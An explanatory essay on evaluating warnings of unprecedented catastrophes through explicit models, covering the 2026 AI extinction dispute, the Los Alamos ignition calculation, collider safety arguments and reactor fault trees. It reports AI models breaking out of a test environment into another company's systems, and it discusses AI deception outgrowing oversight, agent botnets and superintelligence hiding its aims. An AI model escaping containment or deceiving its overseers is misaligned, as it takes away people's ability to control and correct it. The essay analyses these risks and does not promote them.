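# Evaluating expert warnings about unprecedented technologies through explicit models

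## What it means to ask for the model behind a warning

Scientists and engineers sometimes warn that a new technology could cause a kind of disaster that has never happened. Decision-makers can't estimate the probability of such a disaster from past frequencies, but they can ask the expert for an explicit model, a written account of how the harm would happen, with its variables, assumptions and quantities open to inspection. The model may be a calculation from physical theory, a diagram of the ways a machine can fail, a chain of premises with a probability for each, a computer simulation, or a set of probabilities that specialists give under a structured procedure. People have asked for such models of nuclear weapons, reactors and the climate. In the 2020s they have also asked for models of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI), but there the request itself is in dispute.

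### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at its rival OpenAI on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), publicly agreed within a day. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from CBS News, reported that Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

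Both men were talking about future systems. In a follow-up printed in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger said he thinks the risk from present models is low. He fears superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the best human minds, and expects it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN today's models might break into computers and damage infrastructure but cannot outsmart humanity.

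So the public had an outline of a mechanism, one number and a deadline. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought this fell short of a scientific claim. She said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that such claims must be falsifiable, or they take on the nature of religious arguments. In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, asked for a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before anyone legislates.

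Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of the AI companies, separated what Coxon knew from what he was guessing. Coxon had worked at both firms and could testify to what people there believe, but not to whether they are right. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) supposed for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, are superintelligent and cannot be unplugged. He argued that someone still has to explain how motive and intelligence lead to the death of every human, and he had never seen anyone do it well. As far as Marcus knew, Coxon had not made an explicit argument at all.

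Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the book Marcus considered the best attempt so far, told CNN that the details don't matter because a system that had improved itself far enough would find methods no human has imagined. He said that if the system had any goal that more computers would help it achieve, and no concern for people, it would by default make the world uninhabitable for them.

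Soares's reply has some merit, because a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict defeat without predicting a single move. But the beginner can consult thousands of recorded games between strong and weak players, and there is no record of a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Soares therefore needs a model that gives other grounds for his confidence, and he can write one down without predicting the moves or naming the weapon. He could explain, for instance, why training would leave a system indifferent to people and why nobody would notice in time to stop it.

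### Cowen's challenge and the replies

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had made a similar complaint three years earlier on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode's summary, which Cowen (2023) reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too ready to give power to the state. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him directly ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He said he had asked well-informed acquaintances for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end", and that none existed after some twenty years of serious discussion. He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, like them or not, and watch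 researchers test them against data.

Cowen did not say that the idea should be dismissed, and he takes the technology seriously. According to a Cato Institute podcast, he signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

Some people replied that Cowen had overlooked existing work. One commenter on the forum post pointed to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises, though the commenter doubted that Cowen would like it. Others listed models of AI progress and automation. One participant noticed that most of those end with a transformed economy and don't go on to show AI killing anyone, which is the part Cowen doubted. Another commenter built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the systems' skill at deception outgrows human oversight. He sent it to Cowen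 and reported that they both thought it was cool but not evidence.

Other people thought the request was misconceived. One of them imagined somebody warning, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and no trend line showed chimpanzees killing more sloths each year. The person giving the warning would have had to tell speculative stories about things called weapons. He would have been right, but without a model of the kind Cowen wants. The example is good, but its author picked it knowing how it turned out, and one could tell equally fluent stories about many animals that never threatened anything.

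A third group made the opposite objection. One commenter on Cowen's challenge argued that nobody knows which technical paths lead to human-level AI, or what goals such a system would have, so any mathematics at this stage is a "pretense of knowledge". He thought it even less productive than arguing over whether the probability of doom is 1%, 10% or 99%.

A middle position was that a fair model of AI risk would use mathematics for the technical questions and judgement for the political ones. Epidemiologists had equations for how COVID spreads but much poorer accounts of how the public would behave. Nobody has an equation for whether the United States and China will fight over Taiwan, so governments run war games and consult specialists. One reply was that an economist does not count a survey of opinions as a model, and would want to see the incentives of companies, regulators and AI systems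 worked out.

Cowen asked people who fear AI to write down their assumptions and to provide data to test them. They can do the first today, and some have. The second is much harder, more because of the nature of the event they fear than because of any lack of diligence.

### Stated and unstated models

Fifteen years before Cowen's interview, Epstein's lecture *Why Model?* (2008) answered the objection that modelling is a pretence of knowledge. Epstein, who simulates epidemics and societies on computers, starts by saying that everyone is a modeller. A person who imagines how a war or an epidemic will unfold is already running a model, and can only choose whether to write it down. The model is usually implicit, so its assumptions are hidden and nobody has checked whether they are consistent or what follows from them.

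The request for a model applies to people who are calm about a technology as much as to those who are worried. The commenter who thought modelling pretentious went on to recommend that people get on with exploring the technology. That advice is sensible only if exploring is reasonably safe, so he too was relying on an estimate of the risk. Xing explained his own estimate by pointing out that recipes for chemical weapons are on the internet, yet attacks are rare because laws and supply-chain controls work. A reader can then ask whether those controls would also stop a buyer with unlimited patience and a thousand false identities.

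Writing a model down lets people change one assumption and see how the result changes. Another advantage Epstein names is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller runs the model over a wide range of inputs to find out which ones matter. This works well for parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers put into a model. It helps much less with model error, a fault in the model's structure, theory or arithmetic. For example, changing the values of the variables in a model won't reveal that another variable is missing.

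He also separates explanation from prediction. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, though geologists can't use it to predict the day of the next one. A model of AI catastrophe need not supply a date either. But geologists have plenty of other evidence for plate tectonics, and a model that yields no forecasts needs some other support.

The first thing to ask for is the mechanism, meaning how the technology would cause the harm. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by writers who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, calls for the "actual pathways" along with the assumptions and mathematics. Marcus also finds the mechanism lacking, because the account given to the public becomes less detailed at the point where the killing starts.

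Hubinger's figure is a P(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which is a wider event, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, but also that anybody who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. A writer at Talking Points Memo, a political news site, called it bullshitting to put probabilities on things you have no framework for.

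That seems fair as a description of many of these numbers, but it is less good as advice, because people need numbers of some sort to make decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) estimates that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. One has to write the calculation down to see that the result depends on what 0.1% means. If it means a tenth of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.9%, the estimate is right for a world of 8.3 billion people. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer is 830,000.

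The last thing to ask is which observations would change the estimate. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon called it a warning shot. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher quoted in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, classed the recent incidents as security incidents, for which better security practice may be the place to start. An event like this can help decide between two views only if the people who hold them say beforehand how likely each view makes it. Coxon came nearer to a test by telling the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but no outcome would contradict a claim that they "could" be.

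### Handling the numbers

The conditional probability P(X|A) is the probability of X given that A is true, and P(X and A) = P(A) × P(X|A). Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance of extinction by AI within ten years, and both think it can happen only if superintelligence arrives in that time. The first gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives and a 20% chance of extinction if it does. The second gives 12.5% and 80%. If superintelligence did arrive in that time, the first forecaster's estimate of extinction would rise to 20% and the second's to 80%.

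A reference class is a set of past cases that somebody considers similar enough to a new case to estimate its probability from their frequency. Suppose 40 new rocket designs have made a first flight and 16 of them failed. The next design then seems to have a 40% chance of failure. But if 20 of those designs came from firms that had flown rockets before, and only 4 of the 20 failed, an experienced firm can claim 20%. Both figures are calculated correctly. The choice of reference class is far wider for AI. It could be classed as a new technology, and no new technology has caused human extinction, or as the arrival of a more intelligent species, which would bring in cases like the giant ground sloths that died out after humans arrived.

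Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "10%" on 200 separate occasions and about 20 of the events occur, she is well calibrated at that level; if 60 occur, her estimates were much too low. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast, which makes Khlaaf's demand hard to apply to Hubinger's number alone. If humanity is alive and well in September 2036, that will not refute him, because his figure made survival the more likely outcome. Epstein explains that a claim is "falsifiable in principle" if one can name observations that would falsify it. There are hardly any such observations for a single probability, but there may be several for the steps behind it, which is a strong practical reason to want the steps.

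A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts once the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the same forecast, it is about 0.11 if the event does not happen and 2.30 if it does. The penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecaster's confidence approaches 100%.

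Both rules reward honesty. Someone who believes the probability is p but announces q expects a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. This no longer holds for human extinction. If the event occurs, nobody remains to score the forecast, so the first term drops out, and the remaining term, (1 − p)q², is smallest at q = 0. Any forecaster who is ever scored on extinction will do best by having said it was impossible, so a good score on that question is no evidence of forecasting skill.

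### What an unprecedented event takes away

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can use decades of records and well-tested atmospheric physics, and she learns the next day whether it rained. Calling a technology "unprecedented" can mean that forecasters lack any of these, and it matters a good deal which are missing.

When a technology is unprecedented, past frequencies are the first kind of evidence to be missing, almost by definition. Before July 1945 nobody had set off a nuclear explosion, so the physicists preparing the first atomic test had no accident rate to look up. Instead, they used a theory of nuclear reactions, parts of which they had tested in laboratories, to calculate whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A tested theory can make up for missing frequencies because it applies to cases nobody has seen yet.

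AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, also has no past frequency and, for the most part, no tested theory. Researchers can measure what current models do, but they cannot derive from established principles what a system far more capable than its makers would aim for, or how it would fare against human opposition. Hubinger effectively admitted this in his own post when he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. A modeller can still write equations, but the most important inputs have to come from somebody's judgement, whereas the 1945 physicists could take many of theirs from experiments.

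Forecasters of an AI takeover also lack feedback. A forecaster without a theory can still become good at the job if she finds out often enough whether she was right, as people who bet on sport do. Forecasters can't get that practice on takeover itself, but they can get it on nearer events, such as how fast models improve, whether safety training still works on more capable models, and how often AI agents break into systems they were told to leave alone. A person with a good record on such questions has earned some trust on similar ones. It is far less clear how much of that trust should carry over to forecasts of human extinction, even after a long run of correct forecasts about software.

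## Ruling out a catastrophe by calculation

A bounding calculation starts from accepted theory and gives every unknown quantity the most dangerous value it could reasonably have. If the disaster still can't happen, the modeller has ruled it out without learning the true values. For example, a ferry captain who doesn't know what his passengers weigh can assume 150 kilograms each. If the ferry would float under that load, he doesn't need to weigh them. If it would sink, he has learned very little, because real passengers are lighter. The calculation can also wrongly rule out a disaster if it leaves out part of the load, such as the passengers' cars.

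The physicists who built the first atomic bombs used this method to find out whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Some critics of AI warnings now treat that work as the standard a serious warning should meet, so its details matter, including what the physicists had to assume.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility among colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the fear in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires enormous temperatures. A bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the planet.

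Robert Oppenheimer, who would later direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's work in Chicago. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's later account, in which the two men also discussed the hydrogen in the oceans. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, a remark reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, soon estimated that the chance of such a catastrophe was very low. In an interview excerpted in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Teller then put a colleague, Emil Konopinski, to work on a proper calculation.

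Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first bomb test. Their secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, was titled *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They reasoned that a reaction can spread only if each newly heated patch of air produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates at every temperature.

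For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy produced per second is proportional to n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q, where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and Q is the energy released by one fusion. The cross-section σ is the effective size of a nucleus as a target for fusion, and the angle brackets mean that σv is averaged over the range of speeds at a given temperature.

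Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen. The three men assumed that it was as large as the nucleus, so that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. They ran the calculation once with this value at all speeds, which ignores the electric repulsion, and once with a correction for the repulsion. They set Q at 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought at all likely, and assumed that every fusion released that much and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced. Because the heat of a bomb might raise clouds of steam over the sea, they also checked reactions between nitrogen and hydrogen, and found that these would not add significantly to the total.

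The main loss is radiation. Electrons in very hot air swerve as they pass nuclei and give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to X-rays, the energy escapes. The authors defined a safety factor:

S = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

If S is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies. They found that S stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at some 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

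The thin margin of 1.6 applies at a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air, a point that retellings sometimes omit. The reaction's fast helium nuclei travel up to about 57 metres, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose the energy it needed to keep burning. By the report's figures, heating a ball of that size to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The report estimates that at most 1% would. Even if such a large ball were heated that far, X-rays crossing it would collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

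Bethe (1946) had already argued publicly, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a bomb would not start a chain reaction in air or water. This was before the Navy tested bombs at sea. He estimated that the air or water around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, against 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in stars, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon takes millions of years to use up the carbon. The greatest risk of error in his estimate was a resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react far more readily than the smooth theory predicts. He therefore assumed the strongest resonance possible, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He added that if the common elements of air and water could burn quickly at such temperatures, the stars would have burned them already. He counted this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers'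 figures for the inside of stars also come from theory.

Konopinski and his colleagues concluded less firmly than their abstract suggests. They thought unlimited burning very unlikely but left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

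Oak Ridge National Laboratory did some of that work in the 1950s, when it built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. It did not tell the young physicists who ran the accelerator why anyone wanted the measurements. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measured values were smaller than the 1946 assumption, as expected for a deliberately pessimistic guess. They also point out that LA-602 omits the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air. The reaction could not ignite anything, but three very good physicists did not list it when they were looking for dangerous reactions with nitrogen.

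### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

American weapon designers conducted the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had expected lithium-6 to react and lithium-7 to be more or less inert, but lithium-7 also broke up in the explosion and supplied extra fuel for fusion.

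The model left out a reaction that existing nuclear theory allowed, so physicists did not have to revise the theory afterwards. The designers had also made a best estimate of the yield, not an upper bound. Assuming that all the lithium reacted would have given a much bigger number, but that assumption only occurs to someone who has already thought of lithium-7 as a possible fuel. The assumptions in LA-602 gave better protection against this kind of mistake, because assuming that every collision between nitrogen nuclei causes fusion covers a whole family of reactions without anyone having to list them.

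### Black holes and strange matter

In 1999, physicists again had to rule out the end of the world, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a new particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a third type of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, and if the collider made a negatively charged lump of it, the lump could attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

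Physicists could not do a calculation like the one in LA-602, because models of strange matter disagree widely about its stability and charge. They used natural collisions to bound the risk instead. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon throughout its history without destroying it, and many of them had more energy than any collider can produce.

This argument has a gap, because debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon flies off at high speed and has little time to react with anything, while two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris behind. Dar, De Rújula and a colleague addressed this in a 1999 paper by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any lumps of strange matter from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside newly forming stars, which they would destroy. The physicists used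 the rate at which stars explode to calculate a probability of disaster below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

The physicist Adrian Kent criticised these assessments in 2004 for mistakes in how different versions of the paper, and Brookhaven's own report, stated the probabilities. Ord and colleagues allow that these may have been typesetting errors, but even a misprint shows that a published risk estimate can be wrong. Kent also objected to calling a small probability reassuring before multiplying it by the number of people at risk. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, a risk of at most 2 in a billion a year over ten years gives an upper bound of 130 expected deaths. The true figure may be zero, but few laboratories would get permission for an experiment with that upper bound.

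In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a deeper flaw in the argument. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same reassuring record even if planets were often destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the uncorrected argument.

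The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it would create a black hole. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) traces how the safety case changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theorists predict but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

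The result was a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who arranged three arguments so that each would still stand if the one before it failed:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay almost immediately.
2. Suppose they don't decay. Cosmic rays would then have been making them on Earth all along, and a black hole with an electric charge would have stopped inside the planet and begun to grow. Only black holes that shed their charge quickly could have spared the Earth so far and still be dangerous at a collider, and the physics that would stop them decaying probably stops them shedding charge too.
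3. Suppose they are stable and neutral after all. In some versions of the theory they would then grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first. In the versions where they grow fast, they would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast-moving ones. Astronomers see white dwarfs and neutron stars far older than that would allow.

Johnson suspects that physicists who keep reaching the same conclusion by new routes may have chosen the conclusion first. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, calling the reviews a foregone conclusion. Mangano worked at CERN, and Giddings was expecting a visiting post there. These are fair reasons to want outsiders to check the work, though few outsiders have the necessary knowledge. Courts had not checked it either. When Johnson (2009) reviewed the lawsuits in *The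 Black Hole Case*, jurisdictional hurdles had kept all of them from a ruling on the merits. Still, people who find a hole in their argument ought to replace it, and the replacements did improve. The 1999 assurance depended on a theory of gravity that nobody had tested at such small scales, whereas the last argument of 2008 depends a good deal on stars that can be observed with a large telescope.

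### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that its authors have really estimated something else, the probability of the catastrophe given that their argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A). Suppose a reader finds the argument very solid and puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at only one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so her total should be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the authors spend another year lowering their figure to one in ten billion, her estimate will hardly change. She would learn more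 from an independent check of their work.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. The raw retraction rate in a large database of biomedical papers is about 6 in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. None of these is quite the right reference class, because a retraction may follow from fraud, many flawed papers are never retracted, and many errors don't change the conclusion. Still, these rates make it hard to believe that any long argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

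To estimate P(A) more carefully, Ord and colleagues split it into three questions: whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model built from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculation is correct (C). If arithmetic slips are independent of the other two, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he calculated from the loss of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a failure of calculation, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If, hypothetically, a theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, a model 99% and a calculation 99.9%, there is a 1.2% chance that the argument fails somewhere. Choosing dangerous values for the unknowns, as the Los Alamos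 physicists did, protects against parameter uncertainty, but it protects against a bad theory or an arithmetic error only if the margin is large enough to cover the error.

The collider arguments had many steps, about 30 in the 1999 calculation of the strange-matter risk. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole calculation would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the probability it was meant to establish.

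Ord and colleagues started from the number of expected deaths that society might accept from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is, must stay below 1.5 in 10 million. If only one argument in 10,000 that looks this good has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be treated as settling the question.

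This is the weakest part of their case, because it depends mostly on P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. Most bad arguments that a collider is safe probably still reach a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the Brookhaven argument, their bound was lower than the one in the 1999 paper. Someone who had never seen a safety report would still have reasons to doubt that a collider could destroy the Earth, and P(X|not A) should take all of them into account. Ord and colleagues do show convincingly that a reader can't adopt the figure in a report as her own, but they can't tell her what to use instead.

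They answer several objections. One is that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate as raise it. That is true in general, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that no argument is ever certain, so some doubt always remains. They reply that a second independent argument reduces the doubt, because both arguments would have to fail for it to matter. If the three black-hole arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Their independence is doubtful, though, since the same two physicists wrote all three and could have made the same mistake more than once.

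This reasoning doesn't forbid every action whose safety can't be proved. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no known mechanism by which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world and the two risks cancel. The paper making this argument might itself be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that it is right brings the estimate in the example to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

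### A confident warning

The formula also lowers very high estimates, which matters more for AI, where some people argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose the probability of extinction is 0.99 if such an argument is sound. A reader thinks the argument has a 0.6 chance of being sound, and that if it isn't, extinction still has a 0.05 chance of happening for other reasons. Her estimate is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.61.

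Another reader, who gives the argument only a 0.2 chance of being sound and agrees with her about everything else, gets about 0.24. Their answers differ only because they disagree about whether the argument is sound. Raising 0.99 to 0.999 would change the first reader's answer by about half a percentage point.

The 0.05 is easy to forget. Finding a flaw in the case for doom does not show that the technology is safe, just as finding a flaw in CERN's safety report does not show that the collider is dangerous. In both cases we are left with whatever we would have believed without the argument. For colliders that is reassuring, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. It is much less clear what we should believe, without such an argument, about machines more capable than ourselves.

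### What a calculation about AI would need

In September 2026 Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommended the physicists of 1942 as a model for the AI industry. The article was partly a response to a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, who worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. It argues that AI may differ from the bomb in many ways, but that the same discipline applies to both, which means taking the frightening hypothesis seriously and investigating until the evidence is strong enough to support the decision.

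When the Trinity test went ahead in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could call igniting the atmosphere impossible. Those measurements came in the 1950s. At the time, the physicists relied on a good theory, very cautious assumptions and their own judgement. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

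Tegmark, who had helped to find the flaw in the collider argument, took up the same precedent in 2025. He and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", defined as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to the odds of igniting the atmosphere that Compton, in a 1959 interview, recalled having been willing to accept. These are usually given as about three in a million. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, however, had calculated a ratio of two energy flows rather than a probability, and a sceptic could check it term by term. If a company announced a Compton constant of 2% without publishing the model that produced it, the public would be much less able to check that number than the ratio of 1.6 in LA-602.

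Such a model would be hard to build. The Los Alamos calculation worked because energy is conserved, so the physicists could add up the energy entering and leaving the fireball without following every particle. Nobody has found a quantity that allows a similar shortcut for an AI system's ability to get its way. There is also no natural evidence to check, like the survival of stars struck by cosmic rays. And an AI system trying to escape control might search for ways around the model's assumptions, which nitrogen could not do, so anything missing from the model is more dangerous than a missing reaction was in 1946.

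A more basic difficulty is that a calculation of this kind cannot bound the risk from superintelligence. The nitrogen calculation still ruled out a catastrophe when every unknown was set to its worst value. For superintelligence, the worst case is that it arrives soon, wants something incompatible with human life, hides this from its makers and can outwit everybody, and the result is extinction. The safest values lead to no catastrophe at all, and every value in between seems reasonable to somebody.

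Calculation may work better for narrower claims. Every copy of a large AI model needs hardware with enough memory and processing power to run it, and an analyst could estimate how many such machines are connected to the internet. If she assumed that the agents Amodei fears could break into all of them, she would have an upper limit on the number of copies running on stolen hardware. That limit might be low enough to be reassuring. But one copy can control many ordinary computers that are too weak to run the model, so she would still have to work out how much harm each copy could do.

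## Fault trees and event trees for nuclear reactors

Worst-case analysis could not rule out a disaster at the first commercial nuclear reactors, because one was plainly possible. If the cooling stopped, the fuel would melt, and if the building around it then leaked, radioactive material would reach the public. The designers needed to know how often this would happen, but they had no past meltdowns at commercial reactors from which to calculate a rate.

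In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. The AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

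Engineers later improved on polling by estimating the probability of an accident from the failure records of the parts that would have to fail together to cause it. Such records exist even for a reactor that has never melted down, because pumps, valves and switches like its own have failed many times, in reactors and elsewhere.

### Estimating an accident from its parts

A fault tree starts with the event that engineers fear and works backwards to its causes. They might write "no water reaches the core" at the top and ask what could bring this about. Where any one of several causes would be enough, they join the causes with an OR gate. Where several things must all go wrong, they use an AND gate. They then ask the same question about each cause, and continue until they reach events with a failure record, such as a pump that doesn't start or a technician who leaves a valve shut. An AND gate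 uses the rule for conditional probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). The rule for an OR gate is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. Cooling fails only if both pumps do, so the fault tree joins the two failures, A and B, with an AND gate. If the failures are independent, P(B|A) equals P(B), and both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. Measuring that rate directly would require starting the pair tens of thousands of times, but a few thousand tests of single pumps are enough to establish the 1 in 100.

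Now suppose that 1 time in 1,000 something disables both pumps at once. A flood might fill the room where they both stand, or a mechanic might have fitted the same wrong part to each. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It enters the tree through an OR gate beside the independent failures. The total is then about 0.001 + 0.0001, or 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times the first answer.

Adding a third identical pump would lower the chance that all the pumps fail by only about 9%, to just over 1 in 1,000, if the same flood or the same mechanic could disable it too. An engineer who forgot the shared cause would think the new pump made the system a hundred times more reliable, because the chance of three independent failures is one in a million.

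An event tree works forwards from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and both pumps then fail in 11 of every 10,000 bursts, the core melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years. If the building contains the radioactivity nine times out of ten, a release happens about once in 9 million reactor-years. Engineers typically use an event tree to lay out the possible accidents and a fault tree to work out the probability at each branch.

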